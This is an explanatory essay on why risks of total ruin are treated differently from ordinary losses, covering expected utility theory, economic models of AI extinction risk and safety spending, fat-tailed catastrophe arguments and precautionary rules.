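# Why people treat risks of total ruin differently from ordinary bad outcomes

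## What is ruin, and how does it differ from a large loss?

Ruin, unlike other large losses, leaves no chance of recovery. Mathematicians first studied it in gambling, where a player who has lost the whole stake cannot place another bet, and in insurance. Other writers have since applied the idea to death, the destruction of ecosystems and human extinction. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether a sensible person should weigh a risk of ruin by the same rules as other risks. Psychologists study how people actually respond to a risk of ruin, including whether it makes them more careful or leads them to avoid thinking about it.

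A gambler starts with £10 and bets £1 at a time on a fair coin. If a bad run leaves the gambler with £1, there is still a one in ten chance of getting back to £10 before going broke. Losing that last £1 makes little difference in money terms, but it removes any chance of recovery. In probability theory, having nothing in this game is an absorbing state, which is a state that a process cannot leave once it has entered it. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base their case for precaution on this idea in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They define ruin by its "unrecoverable losses" and contrast it with the ordinary swings of a system, even drastic ones, from which the system can recover.

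A loss is ruin if it ends all chance of further gain, whatever its size. *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task* (Maier, Harris and colleagues, 2024), which presents a laboratory game of repeated bets, separates extinction events from "black swan" losses, which take all of a player's earnings but let play go on. In one version of the game, a fatal draw stops all further earning but players keep what they have won; in the other, it takes their past winnings as well. Both fatal draws are ruin. A black swan is not, even though it may cost the player more money than a fatal draw that leaves past winnings alone.

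### The features of ruin

Someone who suffers ruin cannot recover, loses everything that would have followed, and cannot learn from the experience. These features often occur together, but the usual examples of ruin differ in which ones they have.

| Loss | Can the loser recover? | Does the loser forfeit everything that would have followed? | Can anyone learn from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal bankruptcy | Usually | No | Yes, the debtor included |
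| Death | No | Yes | Only other people |
| Loss of a species or a wilderness | People cannot restore it | People forfeit only what depended on it | Yes |
| Permanent collapse of human prospects, with survivors | No | Most of it | Yes, but too late to use |
| Human extinction | No | Yes | No |

Bankruptcy without recovery is a standard example of ruin, but most legal bankruptcies allow recovery. U.S. Courts' *Process*, a guide to American bankruptcy law, describes a "fresh start" as a basic goal of that law. Chapter 7 of the bankruptcy code normally releases a person from many debts within a few months of filing. A company that reorganises under Chapter 11 keeps trading, repays part of its debt and emerges owing less. When a company closes for good, its owners and staff can still start again elsewhere, so the closure is ruin for the company but a setback for them.

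The same event can be ruin on one scale and not on another. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) calls a risk "endurable" if its victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them permanently. Death is terminal for a person, and so are permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime in prison. A conventional world war would be endurable for humanity but terminal for many of the people caught in it.

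Environmental losses show why irreversibility alone does not make a loss ruinous. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs one way, so even an afternoon spent on tennis is gone for good. He keeps two narrower meanings. In the first, a step closes off options, and it can be worth paying to keep them open while knowledge improves. The OECD, writing on cost-benefit analysis, calls the value of what one learns by delaying such a step quasi-option value. In the second, the thing lost differs in kind from anything that could replace it, as an extinct species does. In both cases the people who caused the loss usually live on and can protect the next species.

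Sunstein's earlier article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harms and another for catastrophic ones. The distinction is useful because a harm can be one without the other. A war can be catastrophic but still allow rebuilding, and the extinction of an obscure beetle species is irreversible but hardly catastrophic. Ruin is always irreversible, but how catastrophic it is depends on the future the loser would otherwise have had.

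Philosophers have worked out this dependence on the lost future most fully for death. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because everything good or bad for a person lies in sensation, and the dead have none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the usual reply, that an event is bad for people if it makes their lives as a whole go worse than they otherwise would have, whether or not they feel it. Someone who lies unconscious through a joyous occasion has missed something good without suffering. Nagel (1970), in *Death*, likewise holds that if death is an evil, it is one "only because of what it deprives us of".

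If that reply is right, the main harm of ruin in general is the gap between the future the loser would have had and the one that follows, and the loser need never experience that gap. Most people consider the death of a child worse than the death of an elderly person, as Maier and colleagues note, and one reason is that the child loses more life. Similarly, when players in their game keep their winnings, a fatal draw forfeits nearly a whole game's earnings if it comes early, but no more than an ordinary blank if it comes in the last round.

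Human extinction prevents everyone who might have lived later from existing. Bostrom's wider term, existential risk, includes any outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), a study of growth and catastrophe under advanced AI, covers both extinction and a future in which people survive but remain locked in a drastically inferior state. Those survivors might understand the mistake but be unable to correct it.

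People have mostly learned to manage dangers by experiencing them. Bostrom lists poisonous foods, car accidents, earthquakes and influenza among the hazards that shaped our habits this way, and argues that trial and error is useless against a danger that can happen only once. Taleb and colleagues add that evidence of ruin arrives too late to help anyone avoid it, and they reject the argument that a danger is unreal because it has not happened yet.

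Past survival is still useful evidence about the risk from old dangers. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) reasoned from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has survived. If natural causes carried an extinction risk of 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. Only a species that has survived can make this calculation, which could bias the result. Under their simplest model of how a species comes to do science, correcting for this raises their upper limits on the risk by less than a factor of two. The correction would matter far more if humans had needed a fixed span of nearly 200,000 years to develop science, which the researchers find implausible. We have no such record of survival for nuclear war, biological warfare and other dangers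 that earlier humans never faced.

### Expected value, utility and risk aversion

Comparing ruin with ordinary losses requires a way to value a risk. Suppose a coin toss pays £120 on heads and costs £100 on tails. Its expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is half of £120 minus half of £100, or £10. Someone who went by expected value alone would take the bet no matter how much money they had.

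In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli argued in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* that nobody can value a risk without considering its utility, meaning how much the gain is worth to the person who gets it. A poor man generally gets more utility than a rich man from the same gain. A common model has utility rise with the logarithm of wealth, so every doubling of wealth adds the same utility.

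The value of the coin toss then depends on how much money a person already has. Someone with £1,000 ends up with either £1,120 or £900. The average of the two utilities equals the utility of having about £1,004 for certain, so the bet is worth £4 and this person should take it. Someone with £200 ends up with either £320 or £100. The average utility is then that of having about £179 for certain, so taking the bet is as bad for this person as losing £21.

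Expected utility is the average just computed, in which each outcome's worth to the person is weighted by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, the theory's basic rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, and economists have used the theory both to advise people and to describe what they do. Risk aversion means preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. It follows when each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The economist Lengwiler, writing on the history of the theory, links risk aversion to the demand for insurance. Economists measure its strength with the risk aversion coefficient, or gamma. At 0 a person goes by expected value alone, at 1 utility is logarithmic, and higher numbers mean greater caution.

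Bernoulli allowed for exceptions to his rule that a given gain is worth less to a richer person. A rich prisoner who has 2,000 ducats and needs 2,000 more to buy his freedom may value that sum more than a poorer man would, because it takes him past a threshold. Ruin is also a threshold, because a gambler who loses his last £1 can no longer bet. That £1 can be worth more than £1 to him if the later bets are worth making.

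### What repetition changes

A single bet hides much of the difference between ruin and a recoverable loss. Let *p* be the chance of ruin each time someone runs a risk, and suppose that the exposures are independent. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − *p*. Surviving *n* of them means surviving every one, which has a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of ruin somewhere along the way is therefore

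1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the risk of ruin is 1% a year, the chance of being ruined at some point is about 10% over ten years, 39% over fifty, 63% over a century and above 99% over five centuries.

Two people might each expect to earn the same income every year for a hundred years. Each year, one has a 1% chance of losing that year's income, and the other has a 1% chance of losing that year's income and all income after it. On average, the first person, whose loss is recoverable, collects 99 years' income, while the second, who risks ruin, collects a little under 63.

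Even when the averages agree, the results do not look alike. A fund that shrinks by exactly 1% a year still holds 37% of its value after a century, and its owners can build it up again. A fund that each year has a 1% chance of vanishing also retains 37% on average, but that average combines a 37% chance of keeping everything with a 63% chance of having nothing. (Ergodicity economics, a school that sets the average over many players against the long-run growth of one, makes much of such cases.)

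Repeated exposure makes ruin certain only if the exposures continue without end and the risk does not shrink fast enough. Taleb and colleagues go further than the formula allows when they conclude from the mathematics of repetition that we must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. A risk of one in ten thousand, their own example, adds up to 1% over a hundred exposures and takes about 6,900 to reach even odds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give a version of the survival formula for a risk that changes over time, in which the chance of survival depends on the total accumulated risk. If a yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total chance of ruin stays below 2% forever. The argument from repetition is therefore strong against a habit or a standing policy, but much weaker against a single gamble or a dangerous period that people can bring to an end.

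### What it means to treat ruin differently

People can treat ruin differently from other losses in how they judge, choose, feel or act. They may judge it worse, as when someone calls extinction far worse than a disaster that leaves a few survivors. They may choose more carefully when one of the options they are given could lead to ruin. They may feel more fear or dread. Or they may do more about it without being given a set of options, for example by donating money, voting or changing how they live.

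None of these guarantees the others. A driver may think death is the worst thing that could happen and still speed to an appointment, which Maier and colleagues describe as common. Feelings may also lag behind judgment. Bostrom suspects that our collective fear is out of proportion to existential threats, partly because nobody has witnessed such a disaster. A survey that asks how bad extinction would be therefore measures judgment, and we can infer little from it about what respondents will do.

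Inaction is especially hard to interpret. Suppose an engineer shows villagers good evidence that the dam above them may burst. Some are cautious and give up something to reduce or avoid the danger, by paying for repairs or moving away. The rest do nothing, and their reasons may differ widely.

Some villagers are in denial. They believe the danger is less likely or less serious than their evidence suggests, because the truth is unpleasant. A villager who doubts the danger because he has studied the engineer's figures and thinks they are mistaken may be wrong, but he is not in denial. Other villagers are fatalists, who accept that the dam may burst but think nothing they do will make much difference. Still others treat the dam as a low priority. They accept the danger and agree that repairs would help, but would rather spend the money on a school.

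Telling these people apart requires knowing more than what they did. A cheap repair that plainly works should persuade many fatalists, and a lower price should persuade some of those who preferred the school. Neither offer addresses the reason a person stays in denial. The sign of denial is a belief that changes with how unpleasant the truth would be, even when the evidence stays the same.

Bostrom's explanation of why scholars had neglected existential risk mixes something close to denial with other causes. He suggests that an aversion to thinking about a depressing topic played a part. But he also says that many of the gravest risks come from technologies people had only begun to understand, and that the subject is speculative and crosses many disciplines. Those reasons could lead people to neglect the subject even if they were willing to think about it.

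The same care is needed with AI. Someone who tells a pollster that AI could end humanity and then does nothing about it has not openly denied the danger. They may think nothing they do would matter, or they may be more worried about paying the rent.

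## Does expected utility theory explain caution about ruin?

Expected utility theory can explain caution about ruin, but only if extra wealth loses its value quickly. The theory treats death and extinction like any other outcome, so a big enough prize can in principle make up for the risk. Whether any prize is big enough depends on the shape of the utility function. Two functions that look similar over ordinary incomes can imply opposite conclusions about whether to take a gamble with everyone's life.

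### A gamble on ten times the consumption

Suppose a gamble either multiplies a person's consumption (what they spend on living) by ten for the rest of their life or kills them at once. How high a chance of death should they accept?

The answer depends on how much people value staying alive. Economists usually start from the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. US government agencies use a similar figure. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) divides the $10 million by the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, which gives $250,000 a year, and puts average American consumption at about $40,000 a year. By this estimate, a year of life is worth roughly six times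 what a person consumes in it.

Let death have a utility of zero and call today's consumption 1. If we choose units in which a little extra consumption today adds utility one for one, a year at today's consumption has a utility of 6. The utility of a year at any other level of consumption *c* is then:

- 6 + log *c* with logarithmic utility (a gamma of 1)
- 7 − 1/*c* with a gamma of 2
- 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) with a gamma of 3

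All three formulas give a utility of 6 today. After a tenfold rise in consumption, utility is about 8.3 with log utility, 6.9 with a gamma of 2 and 6.495 with a gamma of 3. Someone who accepts a chance of death *p* gets the higher utility with probability 1 − *p* and zero otherwise, so the gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*) times the higher utility is more than 6. The highest acceptable chance of death is about 28% with log utility, 13% with a gamma of 2 and 7.6% with a gamma of 3. Someone who valued every extra dollar equally would accept a chance of up to 60%.

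The differences grow with the prize. This table gives the highest acceptable chance of death for larger and larger prizes.

| Consumption if the gamble succeeds | Log utility | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 28% | 13% | 7.6% |
| 100 times today's | 43% | 14.2% | 7.7% |
| A million times today's | 70% | 14.3% | 7.7% |
| Growing without limit | Approaches 100% | Approaches 14.3% | Approaches 7.7% |

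Log utility, which also underlies the Kelly rule for sizing bets, is unbounded. It rises slowly, but enough consumption will take it past any number, so for any risk short of certain death, a large enough prize can justify taking it. When gamma is above 1, utility has an upper bound. If a year of life is worth six times consumption, that bound is 7 for a gamma of 2 and 6.5 for a gamma of 3, and the acceptable chance of death can never exceed 1/(1 + 6(gamma − 1)), whatever the prize.

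The name "risk aversion" is a little misleading here. A higher gamma makes the prize worth less, but it does not make death any worse, because death has a utility of zero in every column. In this theory, people are cautious about ruin because they have little left to gain. A person with a gamma of 3, for example, already has 6 of a possible 6.5 points.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

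In a 2024 paper in *American Economic Review: Insights*, Jones applied this trade-off to AI. In his simplest model, each year of running advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of human extinction, a rate he made up for illustration. Society chooses how many years to run it, faces the whole risk at once and, if it survives, keeps the higher consumption forever.

In this model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. Running it for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, when the growth only just makes up for the risk. A year of life starts out worth six times annual consumption, and this ratio rises as people grow richer. With log utility, which corresponds to a gamma (the coefficient of relative risk aversion) of 1, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the ratio reaches ten, so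 society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction. With a gamma of 2, the ratio reaches ten after consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a total risk of 4%. With a gamma of 3, the best choice is to run the AI for 2.4 years, at a total risk of about 2%.

These results are sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If it is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when life is worth five times consumption. Life is already worth six times consumption, so even with log utility, society should not run the AI at all, rather than run it for 40 years. No existing evidence could settle whether the risk is 1% or 2%.

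The advice also varies with income. With a gamma of 2, someone living on half the American average would value a year of life at only two and a half times their own consumption. That person should accept even the 2% yearly risk for a while, although the average American should refuse it. Jones concludes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to risk their lives for much higher living standards.

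Jones's second model is closer to a real decision. Society chooses whether to adopt AI, and adoption carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year after allowing for births, leaving aside how extinction risk itself should affect discounting. He calculates the highest extinction risk at which adoption is still worthwhile.

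| What AI delivers if humanity survives | Almost log utility | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With a gamma of 2, even infinite consumption justifies only a 7.1% risk, half the 14.3% limit in the earlier gamble. The limit is lower because a society that refuses AI gives up less than the gambler who refused. The gambler stayed at today's consumption forever, while the society keeps growing at 2% a year and gets closer to the ceiling anyway.

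Longer life can raise total utility beyond the ceiling that limits gains from consumption. With a gamma of 2, unlimited consumption can add at most one point of utility to a year that already has six, while an extra year of life at today's consumption adds another six. Jones describes longer life and extinction risk as "in the same units" because both change how much life there is.

We can see the size of the effect by ignoring consumption growth. The discount rate and the death rate together reduce the weight on each successive year by 2%, so a steady six points a year is worth 6 divided by 0.02, or 300. If the death rate is halved, the total is 6 divided by 0.015, or 400. A 25% risk of extinction lowers the expected total back to 300, so society should accept a risk of up to 25% for the medical gains alone. These gains account for nearly all of the 26.5% to 30% in the table.

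A society that cares more about the distant future has more to lose from extinction, but it also has more to gain from longer lives. When Jones lowered the discount rate far enough, the acceptable risk with halved mortality rose above 90%. I would not put much weight on that figure, 

because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. The combined rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05% a year, which makes the future worth eleven times as much.

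The case for accepting a large risk also assumes that AI is the only route to longer life and that waiting would not make AI safer. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further research can no longer reduce the risk.

The cautious versions imply that a year of life can have negative utility for poor people. With a gamma of 2, this happens when consumption falls below a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700. With a gamma of 3, the threshold is about $11,000. Many people live on less and plainly want to go on living. A formula that fits what Americans pay for safety may therefore be a poor guide to how much other people have to lose.

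### How much to pay for a lower risk

A second question is how much to spend on safety if AI is coming anyway. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) started with the same $10 million value of life, which is about 180 times yearly consumption per person on his newer figures. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. The spending would protect all of a person's remaining years, so it is reasonable to spread the cost over a decade or two.

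The right amount to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's baseline, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. If only people alive today count, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

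Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different inputs, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. Spending nothing is best when the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, for example, assuming a risk of 0.1% instead of 1% is enough to make zero spending best. The 65% depends on the ranges Jones chose and is not the probability that safety spending is worthwhile. Nobody has measured how much extinction risk a given sum would remove.

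For comparison, Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He does not claim that this was the right amount, but it shows that people will bear large costs to avoid a risk of that size.

Growiec and Prettner calculate much stricter limits on the risk itself. They imagine a benevolent planner who can either keep growth at 1.75% a year or raise it to 30% by letting AI take over the main economic decisions. With a 3% discount rate and a gamma of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. The limit is about 0.001% with a gamma of 2 and 45% with log utility. With a gamma of 0.7, the planner should accept any risk short of certain extinction.

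These limits are lower than Jones's mainly because the two models value life differently. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a subsistence level of consumption. Their results match a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence, which makes a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption when gamma is 1.5. Jones values it at six times yearly consumption. With his value, the acceptable risk in their baseline rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that more caution is warranted when gamma is higher still holds, but 0.28% is a poor estimate of the risk ordinary people would accept.

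Their estimates of what safety is worth depend less on this choice. With log utility, the planner should give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers that only to about 80%. The sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because consumption in this scenario grows by 30% a year and would return to today's level in about seven years.

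Growiec and Prettner raise a caution that also applies to Jones's models. A single parameter, gamma, determines both how people spread consumption over time and how much extinction risk they should accept. Someone with a high gamma strongly prefers steady consumption, so they have little reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later. It is not obvious that such a person would also be unusually careful about extinction. Growiec and Prettner suggest using a more general utility function that separates attitudes to risk from attitudes to timing.

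### When the worst case has no floor

In these models the worst outcome is death, with a utility of zero. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Weitzman (2009) examined what happens if utility has no lower limit. With a gamma of 2, utility has an upper limit but can fall indefinitely. The formula 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a fraction of today's, gives −993 for someone living on a thousandth of today's consumption.

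Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster that cuts consumption to a half, a 1 in 200 chance of one that cuts it to a quarter, a 1 in 400 chance of one that cuts it to an eighth, and so on forever. Each disaster is half as likely as the one before, but the utility lost roughly doubles. Each therefore adds about the same amount to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. If each disaster were a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would be finite.

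A probability distribution has a fat tail if the chance of extreme outcomes shrinks slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman argued that fat tails can come from our ignorance. Suppose growth in consumption, measured on a logarithmic scale, follows a bell curve, but nobody knows how wide the curve is. Past observations help us estimate the width, but no finite number of them can rule out a much wider curve. Averaging over all possible widths produces a distribution with fat tails. As we consider more severe collapses in consumption, their probability then shrinks more slowly than the value of an extra unit of consumption grows, so the expected value of that unit is infinite. On this argument, society should apparently give up almost anything today to secure a little more consumption in the future.

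Weitzman made the answer finite by assuming that people die below some minimum level of consumption. He linked that minimum to something like the value of a statistical life for a whole civilisation. With a gamma of 2, valuing civilisation at 100 times yearly consumption per person puts the minimum at about 1% of today's level, and valuing it at 1,000 times lowers the minimum to 0.1%. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of extra future consumption grows without limit as the value of civilisation does. The finite answer may therefore depend heavily on the value assigned to civilisation, which nobody knows.

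The economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem applies only under limited conditions, and he developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One condition is that consumption near zero is infinitely bad. If so, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how unlikely it was to hit the Earth. Nordhaus finds this absurd and prefers to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

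The tail must also be fat enough for the level of risk aversion. To test this, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He concluded that large disasters become rare too quickly to produce an infinite result unless gamma is about 4 or more, which is higher than economists normally observe. This is only weak evidence about global ruin, because every disaster in his data left survivors and other countries that could trade with them or send aid.

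Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policies. If no available policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes, however bad, should not affect the choice between policies.

Weitzman had already answered the first version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He wrote that his main ideas did not depend on the particular mathematics, and that Nordhaus used the same kind of utility function in his own climate models. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, climate policy recommendations based on his models may be unreliable too.

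Nordhaus is more convincing than Weitzman about infinity, especially in the case of extinction, because consumption cannot fall any further once everyone has died. But Weitzman is still right to make the more modest claim that a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the extreme cases may be badly wrong when nobody can say how likely a collapse is or how much civilisation is worth.

### What the theory leaves unexplained

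In Jones's models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same 10% risk either way. He notes that many people feel the two should not count equally. Giving weight to future generations explains part of the difference, since only extinction prevents all of them from existing. Growiec and Prettner suggest that evolution may also have made people more averse to a shared risk than to separate individual risks, because a group can replace some of its members but not all of them at once.

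The theory also has trouble explaining people who would refuse to accept any chance of extinction, however small, in exchange for wealth. If utility is bounded, there is a limit to the risk they should accept, but that limit is above zero. Refusing every such risk conflicts with the theory's continuity assumption, which implies that a small enough chance of even the worst outcome is worth taking for a real gain.

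Expected utility theory alone also can't explain why people spend so little on a danger many of them say they take seriously. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. One percent of American GDP would be thousands of times more. Denial, fatalism and other priorities may all contribute. People may also leave the spending to others, since anyone who pays to reduce the risk of extinction bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

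## Should ruin be avoided at any price?

Under expected utility theory, a large enough gain can outweigh any risk of ruin, as long as the loss is finite. Some writers on risk hold instead that survival comes first, so no gain can justify a risk of ruin. That rule is too strong, because it would forbid much of ordinary life and gives no answer when every option carries some risk of ruin. Weaker rules can still make people more careful about ruin than expected utility theory would.

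### Rules that put survival first

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule for investors. The investor decides what size of loss would be a disaster, such as a tenth of their savings, and picks the portfolio least likely to lose more than that. A journal note on the rule, *Comment* (2009), describes its aim as economic survival and contrasts the rule with Harry Markowitz's method, which maximises the investor's expected utility.

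If returns follow a bell curve, the chance of disaster depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average return from the disaster level. According to *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015), Roy's rule then amounts to maximising the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of return per unit of risk.

Suppose one fund returns 5% on average with a standard deviation of 5%, and another returns 10% with a standard deviation of 15%. If disaster means losing 10%, the first fund has about a 0.1% chance of disaster and the second about 9%, so an investor following Roy's rule would choose the first. But an investor who must earn at least 4% to keep their house should choose the second under the same rule, even though its returns vary more, because it has a 34% chance of falling short and the first has a 42% chance.

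The rule also distinguishes outcomes only by whether they fall above or below the line, so missing the target by £1 counts as much as losing everything. This is the same as maximising expected utility when every outcome above the line has a utility of 1 and every outcome below it has a utility of 0. Few people would accept that as a description of what they want.

Insurers face the same problem over many years. An insurer starts with a reserve, collects premiums steadily and pays claims that arrive at random. Actuaries calculate the chance of ruin, meaning that the reserve ever runs out. Suppose, in the standard model, that premiums exceed expected claims by 10% and that claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small claims and few large ones. An insurer with a reserve worth 25 average claims has a 9% chance of ruin. A reserve of 50 average claims lowers this to 1%, and a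 reserve of 100 lowers it to 0.01%.

No finite reserve lowers an insurer's chance of ruin to zero, so an insurer that refused every risk of ruin could not sell insurance. It can instead choose a chance of ruin it will accept and seek profit within that limit. An insurer can keep taking risks forever without being certain of ruin, because profits tend to build up its reserve and make ruin less and less likely. If premiums only just covered expected claims, ruin would eventually be certain, whatever the starting reserve.

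### The case for an absolute rule

Taleb and colleagues defend a much stricter rule for dangers to humanity or to life on Earth. Their reasoning has five steps.

1. Ruin is permanent.
2. If one small risk of ruin seems reasonable, the next one will seem reasonable too.
3. As people keep taking such risks, the chance of eventual ruin approaches certainty.
4. We should measure a harm over the whole time it lasts. Ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite.
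5. Any chance of an infinite harm outweighs any finite gain.

They conclude from the first three steps that we must treat a genuine risk of ruin as if ruin were inevitable, and from the last two that cost-benefit analysis does not apply to ruin. In their view, anyone who proposes an action that might cause ruin must first show, with near certainty, that the action is safe.

The second step is doubtful. A patient who accepts a dangerous operation to cure a fatal illness has no reason to accept an equally dangerous one to improve their looks. People can also limit the total risk they take, as insurers do, and then the third step fails too.

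A bigger problem with the fourth step is that the future lost to ruin may be finite. Suppose natural hazards gave humanity a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction each year, a figure that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered almost certainly too high. Humanity could then expect to last about 14,000 more years. A lower risk would mean a longer future, but still a finite one unless the risk fell towards zero.

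Measuring harm by how long it lasts also makes some benefits infinite. The eradication of smallpox, for example, helps every later generation. If permanence makes a harm infinite, it should make a benefit infinite too, and then the fifth step no longer favours caution. If harms are infinite, we also can't compare dangers by their expected loss. A one in a million chance of an infinite loss and a one in two chance of the same loss are both infinitely bad in expectation, yet everyone would prefer the first.

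Taleb and colleagues have a stronger argument that doubt about a scientific model should make people more cautious. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve and ruin lies five standard deviations below the expected outcome, so its chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. If the model is less reliable than people thought and the true spread is twice as wide, the chance rises to about 1 in 160. Someone who distrusts climate models therefore has reason to worry more about climate change. This argument works even if the harm is finite.

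### Why people cross the street

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2005) point out in *Value and Unacceptable Risk* that people cross busy streets to save a little money. People who think death is infinitely bad should never risk their lives for such a small gain. This is the usual defence of expected utility theory's continuity assumption, which implies that some chance of death is small enough to be worth taking even for a small gain.

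People might be wrong to accept a risk of ruin, so their behaviour alone cannot show whether ruin should be avoided at any price. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask whether someone who refused such a risk would have to be unreasonable.

One argument that people should sometimes accept a risk of ruin starts with small losses. Imagine five outcomes, each only slightly worse than the one before, that lead from a comfortable life to a disaster. Someone with the second-best outcome might accept a 90% chance of moving up one step and a 10% chance of moving down one. Suppose they would accept the same odds at the third and fourth outcomes. If we replace each intermediate outcome with the gamble they would accept in its place, the second-best outcome is no better than a gamble that carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster and offers at most one small step up.

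Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to reject one of the assumptions. They could say that one of the steps is infinitely large, or that swapping equally good prizes can change the value of a gamble. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt the assumption that people will always accept the gamble when the steps are small. That assumption resembles the ancient puzzle about a heap of sand, in which removing one grain never seems to matter but removing enough of them leaves no heap.

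Refusing every tiny risk also becomes expensive. Suppose someone turns down a dollar a million times, each time to avoid a one in a trillion chance of death. They have given up $1 million to avoid a total risk of one in a million. If they value their life at $10 million, roughly the figure US government agencies use, avoiding that risk is worth only $10. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that a single refusal can be reasonable even if a policy of refusing is not. Taleb and colleagues instead use repetition to argue for refusing small risks. Their argument and the dollar example are both reasons to judge the policy as a whole, and whether to refuse then depends on how large the risks and gains are.

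Taleb and colleagues answer the example of the street by noting that pedestrians look before they cross, that one person's death does not cause everyone else to die, and that every human life ends anyway. They therefore apply their rule only to systemic harm, which can spread through a whole society or ecosystem.

This explains why people may cross the street, but it does not show that extinction is infinitely bad. Taleb and colleagues also treat some risks to the whole planet as practically zero, such as the risk that scratching one's nose will set off a chain of events that ends life on Earth. They reason that nature has survived trillions of small disturbances. So even their rule needs a threshold below which people may ignore a risk.

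### When every option is dangerous

A strict rule against risk can forbid every option. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever harm is possible, leads "in no direction at all". A ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal, which warms the climate. Long safety trials protect some patients from harmful drugs but deny others drugs that would have saved them. Sunstein accepts the weaker principle that governments may act against a danger before they have proof of it.

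Limiting the rule to systemic harm excludes many of these examples. Delaying a drug can lead to many deaths, but it does not threaten humanity, so Taleb and colleagues would allow governments to weigh the harms and benefits. They would treat small-scale nuclear power the same way. In their view, genetically modified crops fall under the strict rule because they can spread and the damage might be irreversible. They compare accepting such crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty.

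The result then depends on which dangers people count as systemic, and they can get this wrong. In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) says that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now look like badly outdated examples of uncertain catastrophe.

The limit also does not help when both options carry a systemic danger. Research on dangerous viruses could cause a pandemic or help to prevent one. A rule against any risk of ruin would forbid both doing the research and stopping it. Roy's rule would at least allow a choice, because it selects the option with the lower total chance of ruin. But if society considered only the chance of ruin, it would have to spend everything it could spare to lower a one in a billion risk to one in two billion.

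The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, offers a more limited rule. As Sunstein explains it, people should choose the option with the least bad worst case if they cannot assign reliable probabilities, care little about the gains they would give up, and could face an unacceptable outcome under the other options. The threat must also be realistic. In Gardiner's example, one option pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second.

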